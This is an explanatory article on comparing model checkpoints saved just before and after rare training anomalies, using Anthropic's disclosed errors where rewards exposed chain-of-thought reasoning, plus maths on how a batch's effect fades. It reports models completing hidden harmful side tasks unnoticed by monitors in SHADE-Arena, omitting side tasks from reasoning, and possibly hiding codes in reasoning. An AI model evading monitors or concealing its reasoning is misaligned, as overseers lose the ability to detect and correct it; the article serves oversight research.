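# Comparing checkpoints from just before and after a rare training anomaly, and how its traces fade

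## What a before-and-after checkpoint comparison is for

A before-and-after checkpoint comparison is a way to find out what a short stretch of training did to an AI model. The developer compares the copies of the model saved just before and just after that stretch, looking for differences in how they behave and in what happens inside them. Developers usually do this after an accident, when they later find in the logs a few training examples that did not belong in the run, or that a bug scored wrongly, and need to know whether the model learned anything from them.

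### Weights, batches and checkpoints

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them. The training program takes a set of examples, called a batch, works out which way to nudge each weight to improve the model's score on that batch, and nudges all the weights at once. This is one weight update, and training repeats it thousands of times with new batches.

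In pretraining, the examples are ordinary text and the score measures how well the model predicts the next word. Post-training, which turns the text predictor into an assistant, relies heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program or a second model grades the attempt, and the update makes well-graded attempts more likely. An episode is one attempt and its grade, called the reward, and a batch in reinforcement learning is a set of episodes. An anomalous episode is one that should not have been in training or that earned the wrong reward.

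Developers save copies of a model's weights during training. These copies are generally called checkpoints, though Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview calls them "snapshots". Ordinary training changes the model, so any two checkpoints differ at least slightly even when nothing has gone wrong between them, and anyone comparing them has to allow for that. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, reports that some snapshots from that model's training did better on tests of dangerous biological and chemical knowledge, and others on tests of hacking or autonomy. Nobody traced these differences to a fault.

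Comparing the weights themselves is easy but mostly useless, because nearly every weight will have changed slightly and people can't interpret a list of billions of tiny changes. Researchers therefore tend to compare activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes between an input text and an output. They run both models on the same texts and look for patterns of activation, called features, that only one model has or that fire more strongly in one of them. This method is called model diffing, after the programmer's "diff" tool, which displays only the lines of code that changed. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) argues for the method because a reviewer who starts from a trusted earlier version needs to check only what is new.

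### Two comparisons that answer different questions

A lot hangs on which two checkpoints go into the diff. Write $\theta_t$ for the weights after update number $t$ and $u_t$ for the change which that update made. The distance from a starting point to the finished model is then a sum over the whole run:

$$\theta_N - \theta_0 = u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_N$$

A final-model diff compares the finished model with an earlier reference, such as the model at the start of post-training, so it includes every update made in between. If the suspected batch was number $k$, its update $u_k$ is one of thousands. It also slightly changes every later update, because each update starts from the weights produced by the earlier ones. A bracket diff compares only the two checkpoints on either side of the suspected batch, called the bracket. Ideally it isolates $u_k$, but in practice the saved checkpoints are further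 apart, so the diff also includes some ordinary updates.

The final-model diff shows how the finished model differs from the reference, which a developer wants to know before a release because users will interact with the finished model. It is poorly suited to finding causes. Anthropic says its own diffing tool can identify a feature that only one model has, but cannot establish whether the developer put it there deliberately or the training data produced it by accident. A single diff can also turn up thousands of features, few of which may matter.

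Comparing the checkpoints from just before and just after an anomaly shows what that stretch of training changed. The cause of any difference is largely known in advance, because only the batches in question affected the model between the two copies. The comparison doesn't show whether the change survives later training. A developer can find a glaring difference between these two checkpoints and no trace of it in the finished model, and both results can be correct.

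Claude Opus 4.6 is a good example of the attribution problem. In a test called SHADE-Arena, a model must complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without a monitoring model noticing the harmful one. Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its private reasoning 74% of the time, and Opus 4.6 only 26% of the time. Anthropic suggests two possible reasons: it trained the newer models partly on reasoning text written by their predecessors, and these models sometimes reason in their answers. But in the same document it disclosed a training error that affected Opus 4.6's reasoning, and two months later it disclosed a larger one affecting the same model. The drop therefore has at least four possible causes, and comparing the two finished models can't show how much each contributed.

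### Two errors at Anthropic

Both errors concern the chain of thought, the text a reasoning model writes for itself before it answers. Overseers read it for signs of bad intent. This works only as long as training does not reward the model for writing reasoning that looks good, so Anthropic tried to grade the model without looking at its chain of thought.

The error that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 affected fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's training episodes. In those episodes, the reward depended partly on the reasoning text. They occurred disproportionately late in training, and in all of them a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse.

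Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, reports that the other error affected about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The code that computed the reward could see the chain of thought, and in some cases so could preference models, which grade answers by how much people would like them. The error occurred in three kinds of task: operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. It had also affected Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so Opus 4.6 had both errors in its training.

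*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that somebody should have caught the 8% error early, since inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward would likely have been enough. At a rate of 8%, a random sample of 100 misses the problem about once in 4,000 tries, whereas at 0.01% it misses it 99 times out of 100. Redwood Research concedes that the small error was harder to spot, but adds that it could still have affected behaviour because it came so late.

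A bracket suits this kind of late, narrow error. The affected episodes have a recognisable subject, so a developer with the training logs could find the batches that contained them and take the nearest checkpoints on either side. But the error was "skewed towards" the later parts rather than confined to them, and Anthropic has not published how many batches were involved, so the developer might need one rather wide bracket or several narrow ones. The 8% error would also have been running in the background, but if it affected neighbouring stretches of training at the same rate, a comparison with one of those stretches would largely cancel it.

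A single pair of checkpoints cannot do the same for the 8% error. If the affected episodes were spread evenly, every batch of 1,000 episodes would contain about 80 of them, so no checkpoint partway through training would fall just before the error. The developer can widen the pair until it encloses every affected episode, but it would then span all of reinforcement learning. That is the same comparison as the final-model diff, which also includes the effects of the other 92% of episodes. If one of the three kinds of task joined the mix partway through training, a pair around that moment would be informative, though it would show the effects of the new tasks and the bug together.

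Even the start of reinforcement learning may not be a clean reference point. Early in training, Anthropic trains each new model on transcripts from older ones. If an older model had learned to leave things out of its reasoning, its successor could pick up the habit before its own reinforcement learning begins, a worry that Redwood Research also raises. For an error this widespread, settling the matter would require comparison with a second training run that never had the bug, which would be expensive.

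*Anthropic Risk Report*, a post by the blogger thezvi, goes through a more recent disclosure, Anthropic's August 2026 report. That report returns to the exposed reasoning and also covers an episode of direct training on misaligned behaviour during a production run. A news item on the trading platform Webull, which is not an ideal source, puts the exposure at 2.7% or more of episodes for the newer models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and says new controls are meant to bring it below 0.1%. Even if Anthropic meets that target, exposure could still affect up to ten times the share of episodes that the small Opus 4.6 error did. The item also says that a data bug led Mythos 5 to learn some undesirable behaviours it was only supposed to flag, and that Anthropic caught and fixed the bug during training. If that account is right, the data bug is a better candidate for a before-and-after comparison than either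 of the reasoning errors, because it had an end date and people were looking at the time.

### What Anthropic concluded about the effects

Anthropic reports no separate test of what the small error did to the model. The same part of the system card describes an experiment on whether Opus 4.6 hides information in the wording of its reasoning. Anthropic fine-tuned two copies of the base model (the model before post-training) on 11,000 maths transcripts from reinforcement learning, one with the original reasoning and one with a paraphrase that would have destroyed any hidden code. The two models scored about the same on a mathematics competition, so whatever the paraphrase erased made little difference to performance.

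That is a sensible experiment, but it has little bearing on the error. The transcripts were maths problems, while the affected episodes were requests for misuse-related reports. Anthropic also used a checkpoint from before the end of training, reasoning that a hidden code would emerge gradually if it emerged at all, and that most of the reinforcement learning was already over. That reasoning is fair for a hidden code, but the error was concentrated late in training, so the checkpoint may predate many of the affected episodes.

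Anthropic says it does not know whether the 8% error significantly affected the model's reasoning, but it considers some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets plausible. Its measurements are mixed. On SHADE-Arena, in transcripts with long reasoning, Mythos Preview completed the side task unnoticed about 3.8% of the time, compared with roughly 0% for earlier models. In another test, where a model has to protect a secret password through a long conversation, Opus 4.6, which has both errors in its history, did best, while Mythos Preview did about as badly as Opus 4.5. If exposed reasoning had simply taught these models to keep secrets, one would expect more consistent results.

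Redwood Research thinks the 8% error significantly reduces confidence in the model's reasoning text. But one of its researchers guesses that such accidents are not the main reason Claude models reveal less in their reasoning than OpenAI's do. He suspects the main reason is their habit of thinking in the answer itself, which the reward is supposed to shape. He is guessing from the outside, and comparing checkpoints from just before and after the error would at least have measured the effect of one possible cause.

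### Footprint, trace and behaviour

The question "Did the bad batch leave anything behind?" can mean at least three things, and much confusion comes from answering one with evidence about another.

The footprint is everything the anomalous batch changed in the weights and activations, compared with a run that never included it. The difference between the checkpoints just before and after the anomaly does not measure the footprint exactly, because a normal batch in the same position would also have changed the weights. Later training can shrink the footprint, spread it around or build on it.

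The trace is the part of the footprint that a given diffing tool can detect. It depends on the tool and on the texts that the researchers run through the two models. When a tool finds nothing, the footprint may have vanished, the tool may be unable to detect it, or the test texts may not have triggered it. For example, a training batch about misuse reports could easily leave no trace when the models are tested on algebra problems.

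A trace can exist without a change in behaviour, meaning how the model responds to prompts, and behaviour can change without a trace. Anthropic found a feature for "American exceptionalism" in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Turning the feature up made the model assert American superiority, but turning it off had no notable effect. So the tool could detect a real internal difference that the model's normal answers did not seem to depend on, at least for the prompts tried. By contrast, suppressing a censorship-related feature in the Chinese model Qwen3-8B made it talk about the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it ordinarily refuses to do.

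Behaviour can also change without anyone identifying an internal difference to go with it, as happened on two tasks with Opus 4.6. Anthropic checked about 200 tasks for signs that the model had got worse between an earlier snapshot and a later one, and found eight. Six had mundane explanations, such as more frequent refusals. The other two both concerned weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had no clear explanation for them and, after a brief look, attributed the drop to harmless variation.

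There has been very little direct testing. Anthropic has not published a bracket diff for either of the reasoning errors, and no published study appears to have bracketed a rare anomaly in a frontier training run and followed its traces through to the finished model. The closest work is Anthropic's diffing of Opus 4.6, in which researchers inspected by hand the features that had changed most between several post-training checkpoints. They saw features for uncertainty and factual accuracy grow stronger on honesty tests, and features for science-fiction AIs grow weaker on misalignment tests, and found nothing that particularly worried them. The method is much the same as for a bracket, but Anthropic describes those checkpoints only as coming from post-training, not as a pair placed around the affected episodes. Such a broad comparison could also miss a change caused by fewer than one episode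 in 10,000.

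## How one batch changes the weights and what later training does to that change

How much of a bad batch's effect is detectable later depends on how much it changed the weights, how much of that change later updates undo, and how far ordinary training moves the weights in the meantime. Fairly simple mathematics gives rough estimates of all three. These estimates are reasonable for small changes in ordinary training, but much less reliable near the start of training and in reinforcement learning.

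### From one update to a footprint

The direction of each update comes from the gradient, which lists how fast the loss (a number that is lower the better the model does on the batch) would rise if each weight increased. In the simplest training method, stochastic gradient descent, update number $t$ is a small step in the opposite direction:

$$u_t = -\eta\, g_t(\theta_{t-1})$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient averaged over the batch and $\eta$ is the learning rate, a small number that sets the length of the step.

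Now imagine two runs that are identical up to update $k$. The real run trains on the bad batch and the imaginary run trains on a normal one, and from then on both runs train on exactly the same batches. Write $\delta_n$ for the footprint, here the difference between their weights, $n$ updates after the bad batch. At the start it is

$$\delta_0 = -\eta\,(g_{\text{bad}} - g_{\text{normal}})$$

If only one episode in a batch of $B$ was bad and the imaginary run skips it, the footprint starts as that episode's gradient times $-\eta/B$. In a batch of 1,000 episodes, the bad episode's gradient has a weight of one thousandth in the average.

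At the next update, both runs compute a gradient on the same batch, but from slightly different weights, so the two gradients differ slightly too. For a small footprint the difference is about $H\delta_0$. Here $H$ is the curvature of the loss, a large table of numbers (a matrix) that gives the change in the gradient for any small change in the weights. The footprint therefore becomes

$$\delta_1 \approx \delta_0 - \eta H_{k+1}\,\delta_0 = (I - \eta H_{k+1})\,\delta_0$$

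where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. Every later update multiplies the footprint by another factor of the same kind:

$$\delta_n \approx (I - \eta H_{k+n})\cdots(I - \eta H_{k+2})(I - \eta H_{k+1})\,\delta_0$$

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) and *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) both derive this product. The second paper traces it to a 2019 paper by Hara and colleagues.

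Two marbles released side by side in a steep bowl end up together at the bottom, but on a nearly flat valley floor they stay about as far apart as they started. A network with billions of weights has both steep and flat directions, and one batch usually pushes the weights along both.

The formula assumes plain gradient descent, but developers mostly use optimizers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each weight and spread a batch's effect over several updates. It also assumes that the footprint stays small enough for the curvature to describe it, and that both runs see the same later data.

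### Fast and slow fading

In a single direction with curvature $h$, each update multiplies the footprint by $1-\eta h$. After $n$ updates, the share that remains is

$$(1-\eta h)^n \approx e^{-\eta h n}$$

so everything depends on the product of learning rate, curvature and number of updates. The shares for four kinds of direction are:

| $\eta h$ | After 1,000 updates | After 10,000 | After 100,000 |
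|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 37% | 0.005% | practically nothing |
| 0.0001 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.00001 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.000001 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Bae and colleagues write that training "forgets" what lies in the high-curvature directions and retains what lies in the low-curvature ones, so a bad batch's effect can almost vanish in some directions while remaining almost unchanged in others. If the learning rate changes during training, the exponent sums $\eta h$ over the individual updates. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, so an anomaly there changes the weights less, but later training also removes less of that change.

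A mixture of such directions can fade quite differently from any one of them. Suppose half of the footprint lies in directions with $\eta h = 0.001$, a quarter in directions ten times slower, an eighth in directions ten times slower again, and so on. About 66% of the footprint then remains after 1,000 updates, 33% after 10,000 and 16% after 100,000. Each tenfold increase in training halves what is left, which is a power law. A single direction that kept 66% after 1,000 updates would keep only about 1.5% after 10,000. The mixture has a long tail because the fast parts disappear early, leaving increasingly slow parts. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) measured power-law forgetting of facts inserted deliberately into training, though a curve of that shape doesn't prove that this mechanism produced it.

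The later data largely determines which directions are steep. In a common approximation, the curvature along a direction is the sum of the squares of the later examples' gradients along it, so a direction is steep if many later examples have large gradients along it. Wang and colleagues give the example of a text about quantum computing seen early in training. It has little influence on the finished model if many similar texts follow, but more if it remains one of the few on its subject.

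The early text loses influence because the model would have learned the same thing from the later texts anyway, not because it has unlearned anything. If a bug affects 8% of episodes throughout a run, as the larger of Anthropic's two errors did, removing any single affected batch might change almost nothing in the finished model, even though the error as a whole changed a lot. A batch's fading influence is therefore reassuring only if the later, similar episodes were scored correctly.

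There is some direct evidence that later training leaves rare material alone. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, studied texts that Pythia, a family of open language models, can recite word for word. They split the effect of an update on the loss for a given text into three factors:

$$\text{change in loss} = -(\text{sensitivity of the text})\times(\text{size of the update})\times(\text{alignment})$$

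Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the update and the direction that would most improve the model on that text. It is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, and negative if the update makes the model worse on that text. Unlike the product formula, this split is exact for the update it describes, including Adam's rescaling.

For memorized texts that occurred more than five times in the training data, alignment with updates from other data turned negative early and kept falling. Other training was constantly overwriting these texts, and the model apparently retained them only because they were repeated. For memorized texts that occurred five times or fewer, alignment with other updates stayed around zero, so other training did little to erase them. The same might be true of an isolated anomalous episode. But the rare texts that the model did not memorize also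 had alignment near zero, so a lack of interference is clearly not enough for memorization. The memorized rare texts were better served by their own updates, with a self-alignment of about 0.25 against 0.18. Eichin and colleagues had only 32 texts in each group. Their evidence is also somewhat indirect, because Pythia's developers did not publish the optimizer's internal state and the updates had to be simulated.

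### One batch's share of the difference

Ordinary training also keeps adding changes, which is a second problem besides fading. Suppose two checkpoints are $n$ updates apart, one of those updates came from the bad batch, and all the updates have about the same length. How much of the difference between the checkpoints is due to the bad batch?

If the ordinary updates behave like a random walk, they point in unrelated directions, which are almost perpendicular in a space with billions of dimensions. By Pythagoras, the total distance after $n$ updates is then $\sqrt{n}$ times the length of one update, so the bad update's length is $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the total. If the ordinary updates all point the same way, the total distance is $n$ times the length of one update, and the bad update's share is only $1/n$.

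| Updates between the checkpoints | Share if ordinary updates are a random walk | Share if they all point the same way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 10% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.01% |

Real training lies between these two cases, since the updates have a common drift as well as a lot of noise. In either case, the checkpoints are best saved as close to the bad batch as possible. The random-walk column gives the more optimistic estimates.

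The table also assumes that the whole batch was bad. If only one episode in a batch of 1,000 was, and the episodes' gradients also point in unrelated directions, its share of that batch's update is $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or about 3%. Its share of the total change is 0.3% after 100 updates and 0.03% after 10,000. Fading reduces this further. A footprint in a direction with $\eta h = 0.0001$ would lose almost two-thirds of its length over the 10,000 updates, reducing the share from 0.03% to roughly 0.01%.

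The three-factor split shows that an update can make up a tiny share of the distance between checkpoints and still cause a large share of the change on a particular text. Suppose almost every ordinary update is perpendicular to the direction that matters for requests for misuse reports, and the bad update is not. The bad update may then account for most of the change on those requests while making up 1% of the total movement. The shares in the table are averages over all directions, but a developer who knows what the bad episodes were about does not have to check every direction.

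### Estimating the effect without a second run

The same product formula lets researchers estimate what a batch did to the finished model without actually training the imaginary one. They compute the footprint at the end of the run, then multiply it by the gradient of the loss on some test question:

$$\Delta \ell_{\text{test}} \approx \nabla \ell_{\text{test}}(\theta_N)^{\top}\,\delta_{N-k}$$

The result approximates how much the batch improves or worsens the model's performance on that question. This method is called unrolled differentiation because it follows the change through each training step.

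The older alternative, influence functions, uses only the finished model and assumes that training has settled at the best possible weights, so it can't account for when an example appeared. Wang and colleagues point out that two copies of the same example receive the same score even if one came at the start of training and the other at the end, so the method can't answer questions about a late anomaly. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) also recommends unrolling for models that have not converged.

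Unrolling is resource-intensive because the exact version needs the weights from every update. According to Bae and colleagues, the largest model it had been used on exactly had only 300,000 parameters. Their own method, Source, divides training into a few segments and uses an average curvature for each. It needs only a few checkpoints (six in their experiments), and they ran it on models of up to 120 million parameters. But it estimates the average effect of an example over a whole segment and ignores the example's exact position, which makes it rather imprecise for a developer who already knows which batch went wrong. To keep the calculation stable, it also replaces the true curvature with an approximation that is never negative, so it can't predict that a footprint will grow.

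Wang and colleagues keep each example's exact position in the training order, but the training program has to save compressed gradients for every example as it runs. For Pythia-410M, trained on 1% of a public text collection called the Pile, this took about 171 gigabytes. They checked the estimates on a small image classifier by retraining it with single examples left out, and the estimates ranked the examples in nearly the right order. They had no such check for language models, and they treated Adam as if it were plain gradient descent.

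With this method they found three phases in the Pythia run. Examples from a very short period at the start strongly influenced the finished model, examples from the long stretch after it had little influence, and influence then rose steadily towards the end. That would make Anthropic's small error, which was concentrated late in training, more worrying than the same number of episodes in the middle. However, Wang and colleagues divided the scores by the learning rate, so the actual influence of late examples rises less steeply if the learning rate falls. The Pythia run was also pretraining on ordinary text, which is quite different from a reward bug in reinforcement learning.

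### When a small change grows

Under this formula, the footprint can also grow, because the loss surface has ridges, where the curvature is negative and each factor is greater than one. With $\eta h = -0.0001$, a footprint would be 2.7 times its original size after 10,000 updates and about 22,000 times after 100,000. The formula would stop applying long before 100,000 updates, because the footprint would be too large.

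Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested how often small changes to a network grow during training. They trained a network partway, copied it, changed the copy slightly, and trained both to the end on the same batches in the same order. One of the changes imitated an extra training step on an ordinary batch, so it is a good approximation of a single batch's effect on the weights. They measured the barrier between the two finished networks, which is how much the loss rises along a straight line from one set of weights to the other. A high barrier indicates that the networks have settled on different solutions.

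In a small image classifier, changing the weights at the very start of training by only 0.01% of their initial size produced a large barrier. Even changing a single weight was enough. The same changes had far less effect 0.5% of the way through training. After the halfway point, only changes of about 10% of the initial weight scale had any measurable effect on the barrier. An anomaly late in a run like this one would almost certainly not lead the model to a different solution.

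It is less clear that the same holds for post-training. Kwok and colleagues also fine-tuned language models from checkpoints at different stages of pretraining. On two of the five tasks they tried with a model called MultiBERT, the most heavily pretrained checkpoint was unexpectedly the least stable. They saw a similar pattern when fine-tuning OLMo, a larger open model, on maths problems. Changes early in fine-tuning again mattered more than late ones. A bad batch in the first steps of post-training may therefore be more dangerous than the amount of pretraining would suggest, although none of these experiments used reinforcement learning.

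The growth also did not follow the formula, which predicts that the distance between the two networks will increase exponentially if the curvature stays constant and negative. Neither the distance nor the barriers grew exponentially. In the fine-tuned language models, the distance between the weights had little or no relation to the height of the barrier, so it is a poor guide to whether two language models have learned different things.

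The networks in these experiments drifted apart even though the changes were only ordinary training steps or random noise. So if a developer trains a second run without the bad batch and it ends up different, some or all of the difference may come from this general sensitivity. Removing a good batch could have made the run drift just as far.

### Feedback through new episodes

In pretraining, the later data don't depend on what the model has learned, so the two imaginary runs can share their batches. This assumption fails in reinforcement learning, because the model produces its own training episodes. A bad batch slightly changes the model's behaviour, and the next update learns from that changed behaviour. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) describes this as a circular dependency between data and model, and warns that estimates which ignore it may contain errors that compound exponentially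 over rounds of training.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, add the loop to the formula. In the simplest case, with one update per round of new episodes, it becomes

$$\delta_{n+1} \approx (I - \eta H + S)\,\delta_n$$

The new term $S$ combines two quantities for each episode: how much more or less likely the footprint makes that episode, and how the episode then changes the weights. As an example with invented numbers, in a direction with $\eta h = 0.001$ and no feedback, 37% of the footprint remains after 1,000 updates. If feedback adds 0.0005 per update, 61% remains. If it adds 0.002, the footprint grows to 2.7 times its original size.

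Whether the feedback helps or hurts depends mostly on the reward. Suppose a bug rewards the model for leaving things out of its reasoning, and the model starts doing so more often. While the bug is active, the additional episodes with omissions earn extra reward, which strengthens the habit. Once the bug is fixed, the same episodes may earn less than their alternatives, so each one gives training a chance to remove the habit. But if the correct reward doesn't depend on the reasoning, as Anthropic intends, there may be no such correction, and the habit would fade only as fast as other training happens to disturb it.

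Liu and colleagues tested how much the feedback term matters on two simulated robots. They removed sets of training data, retrained with newly generated episodes and compared the results with their predictions. On one robot, the formula scored 0.192 with feedback and 0.191 without it, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. On the other, both versions scored 0.218. A simpler method that looks only at the immediate update scored lower, at 0.055 and 0.138. Following a change through later updates therefore improved the predictions, but including the feedback term made almost no difference. However, the test covered only two rounds of training, which gives feedback little time to build up, and scores of about 0.2 mean that even the better estimates missed most of what happened. Liu and colleagues say that the result may not hold everywhere and that when feedback becomes dominant is still an open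 question.

Even without strong feedback, the immediate effect of an episode can be misleading. In a simulated moon landing, Liu and colleagues found episodes that looked harmful over a short horizon but improved the model's flying over a longer one, and others that did the opposite. They also used the version of their estimates without feedback to filter training data for GPT-Neo 2.7B, a small language model they were training to be less toxic. The filtered run reduced toxicity more than three times as fast as the standard one, which suggests that the estimates are informative for language models too.

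Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, distinguishes two ways to define an episode's effect: keep all the later episodes as they were, or let the changed model generate new ones. He proves that the two effects can have opposite signs, even for a learner that only chooses between two options twice. His informal explanation is less convincing, because it relies on a reward of zero, which would not change the learner under the learning rule he gives. For this learner, the difference between the two effects shrinks with the square of the learning rate, provided the learner never becomes nearly certain of either choice. Language models are often nearly certain of the next word, so relying on that result for them would be risky.

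Rege also shows that if the model affects later data only through its own actions, the recorded episodes can be enough to work out the second answer. A setup with a fixed list of tasks and a fixed grader would meet this condition. The developer can then reweight each recorded episode by how much more or less likely the changed model would have been to produce it. These weights multiply from one episode to the next, however, so over thousands of updates a few episodes would dominate the estimate and make it very noisy.

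## Placing the two checkpoints and building a comparison run

A developer who kept the right files can measure what a batch did instead of estimating it. The simplest way is to compare the change between checkpoints from before and after the batch with the change over a few ordinary stretches of training. Re-running part of the training with and without the batch is better but takes more compute.

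### Finding the batch and the checkpoint before it

The developer starts with the data log, which lists the examples or episodes that went into each update. The log can be hard to follow because large training runs rarely go straight from the first update to the last. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on six open language models, gives an unusually full history of such runs. While pretraining the largest model, the engineers rewound the run past its latest checkpoint 40 times, once by 4,217 updates, and resumed training from there. A bad batch on one of the abandoned branches affected the final model only if the engineers trained on it again after rewinding. The step counter also restarted partway through, so "step 150,000" refers to two different updates.

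Data can also move to a later update. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) reports that the Ling language models were trained with a method that skips any update that makes the loss jump and mixes its data into later batches at random. It is therefore safer to search the log for the anomalous episodes than for a step number, and to note every update that included them.

The first checkpoint of the bracket is the last one saved before any of those updates. How close it is to them depends largely on how soon somebody notices the problem. The K2 Team saved a checkpoint about every 250 updates, but later deleted most of them and usually kept one for every 5,000 updates. By the estimates in the previous section, one bad batch makes up between 0.4% and 6% of the difference between checkpoints 250 updates apart, and between 0.02% and 1.4% for checkpoints 5,000 updates apart.

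### How long to wait before the second checkpoint

It may seem best to take the second checkpoint immediately after the bad update, before other batches add their own changes. With Adam, the usual optimizer, that is often too early. Adam keeps two running averages, which Molybog, Albert and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning*, write out in full. Without some corrections that matter only at the start of training, they are

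$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

and the update is

$$u_t = -\eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The first average, $m_t$, is called momentum. With the common setting $\beta_1 = 0.9$, a batch's gradient has a weight of 0.1 in its own update, 0.09 in the next one, and so on. As long as the second average stays about the same, the share of the batch's total push that has reached the weights after $n$ updates is $1-0.9^n$:

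| Updates, counting the batch's own | Share of its push that has reached the weights |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 22 | 90% |
| 50 | 99.5% |

Chang and colleagues saw this delay when they inserted invented facts into training. The model's probability of giving the right answer kept rising for several updates after the one that contained the fact, so they used the highest value within 50 updates as the full initial effect. By then, the gradient's weight has fallen to about 0.5% of its initial value. The footprint fades little in that time. Even in a direction with $\eta h = 0.001$, about 95% of it remains.

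The second average, $v_t$, can retain the effect of an unusually large gradient for much longer. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$, the setting in both *K2-Horizon* and the work of Molybog and colleagues, a gradient's weight takes about 100 updates to fall to 0.5% of its initial value. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, another common setting, it takes about 5,300. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) reports this slow decay in a language model, where parts of the second average shrank to 0.999003 times their previous value with each update before each of seven jumps in the loss.

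Adam divides by the square root of this average, so one huge gradient makes later updates smaller. Suppose a bad batch's gradient for one weight is 100 times the usual size. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, later updates to that weight are at first about 3.3 times smaller than normal, and still less than half their normal size 1,000 updates later. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$, they are at first about 22 times smaller but almost back to normal after 200 updates. For a while, the model therefore learns less than it should from good batches. Developers usually cap the length of the gradient, which limits the problem. Waiting thousands of updates for the average to recover would obscure the batch's other effects, so inspecting the average itself makes more sense if the developer saved it.

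The developer has to weigh the delay against the extra ordinary change in a wider bracket. Suppose the run has a checkpoint every 250 updates and the bad batch came 10 updates before one of them. That checkpoint contains 65% of the batch's push. The next one contains practically all of it, 1.5 times as much, but using it widens the bracket to 500 updates. If ordinary updates behave like a random walk, ordinary change grows only by a factor of 1.4, so the wider bracket is slightly better. If they all point the same way, ordinary change doubles and the wider bracket is worse. By this rough calculation, skipping a checkpoint is worthwhile only if the batch came within about 11 updates of it in the first case, or about 6 in the second.

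In most cases, then, the nearest following checkpoint is the right one. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) also found that, on average, memorization of a stretch of training data in GPT-2 and Pythia was highest at the checkpoint immediately after it. They measured memorization as the average loss on texts the model had never seen minus its loss on a given training text.

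### Choosing control brackets

To account for the effects of ordinary training, the developer also needs a control bracket, a pair of checkpoints as far apart as the pair around the anomaly but surrounding batches believed to be normal. It should come from nearby in the run, with the same learning rate, batch size and mix of tasks, and should not span a point where the engineers changed the training setup. For example, the K2 Team discarded Adam's averages at the start of the second phase of training and raised the learning rate again from nearly zero. A control bracket across that point would show an unusually large change for reasons unrelated to the data.

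In reinforcement learning, the topic of the episodes also matters. If the bad episodes were all requests for misuse reports, a control bracket of only maths problems would mix the bug's effect with the differences between misuse requests and maths. The best control has correctly scored requests of the same kind. Brackets from before the anomaly are the cleanest, but later ones are still usable because both checkpoints contain the footprint, so most of it cancels when the two are compared.

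*BioMatrix* (2026), which describes a model trained on biological sequences, molecular structures and text, reports a simple before-and-after comparison. The training loss jumped several times and recovered within a few updates. The developers tested checkpoints from before and after each prominent jump on held-out data and found essentially the same loss. This is a sensible check for general damage, but it would probably miss a change limited to one rare kind of request, because the loss is averaged over the whole test set.

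### Replaying the segment with and without the batch

Even a narrow bracket includes ordinary updates, but a replay lets the developer cancel most of their effect. The developer loads the training state from before the bad batch, including Adam's two averages, and trains from it twice. Both runs use the same data in the same order, except that one replaces the bad batch with an ordinary one. Apart from some noise, the difference between the two results is the footprint $\delta_n$ from the previous section.

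The choice of substitute determines what the comparison measures. If the developer leaves the batch out, one run gets one fewer update, which is itself a difference between the runs. If an example did not belong in the training data, another example from the same source is a natural replacement. If the reward was wrong, the best substitute is the same episode with the correct reward, because both runs then train on the same task and differ only in the bug.

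Chang and colleagues used much of this design in their experiments with invented facts. They resumed training from intermediate checkpoints of OLMo, whose developers published the optimizer states and the order of the data. They restored the optimizer and the learning-rate schedule and continued on the original data, but replaced part of some batches with a fictional passage. A developer investigating an accident would instead remove the offending text.

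Researchers can practise on public checkpoints that are fairly close to such pairs. LLM360's *K2 Loss Spike 2* comes from training an earlier 65-billion-parameter K2 model. The model's loss rose and stayed high for about 34 checkpoints, so the team restarted from the last good checkpoint, then restarted again after a second jump. The team also published a corresponding normal checkpoint for every one from the bad stretches. But a loss spike this long is a much larger disturbance than a few wrongly scored episodes, so a tool that finds the difference here could easily miss a small reward bug.

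### Noise from the hardware

Two replays of the same batches from the same state usually don't end at exactly the same weights. Computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the terms, and graphics processors don't always add them in the same order. The next update then starts from slightly different weights, and the gap tends to grow.

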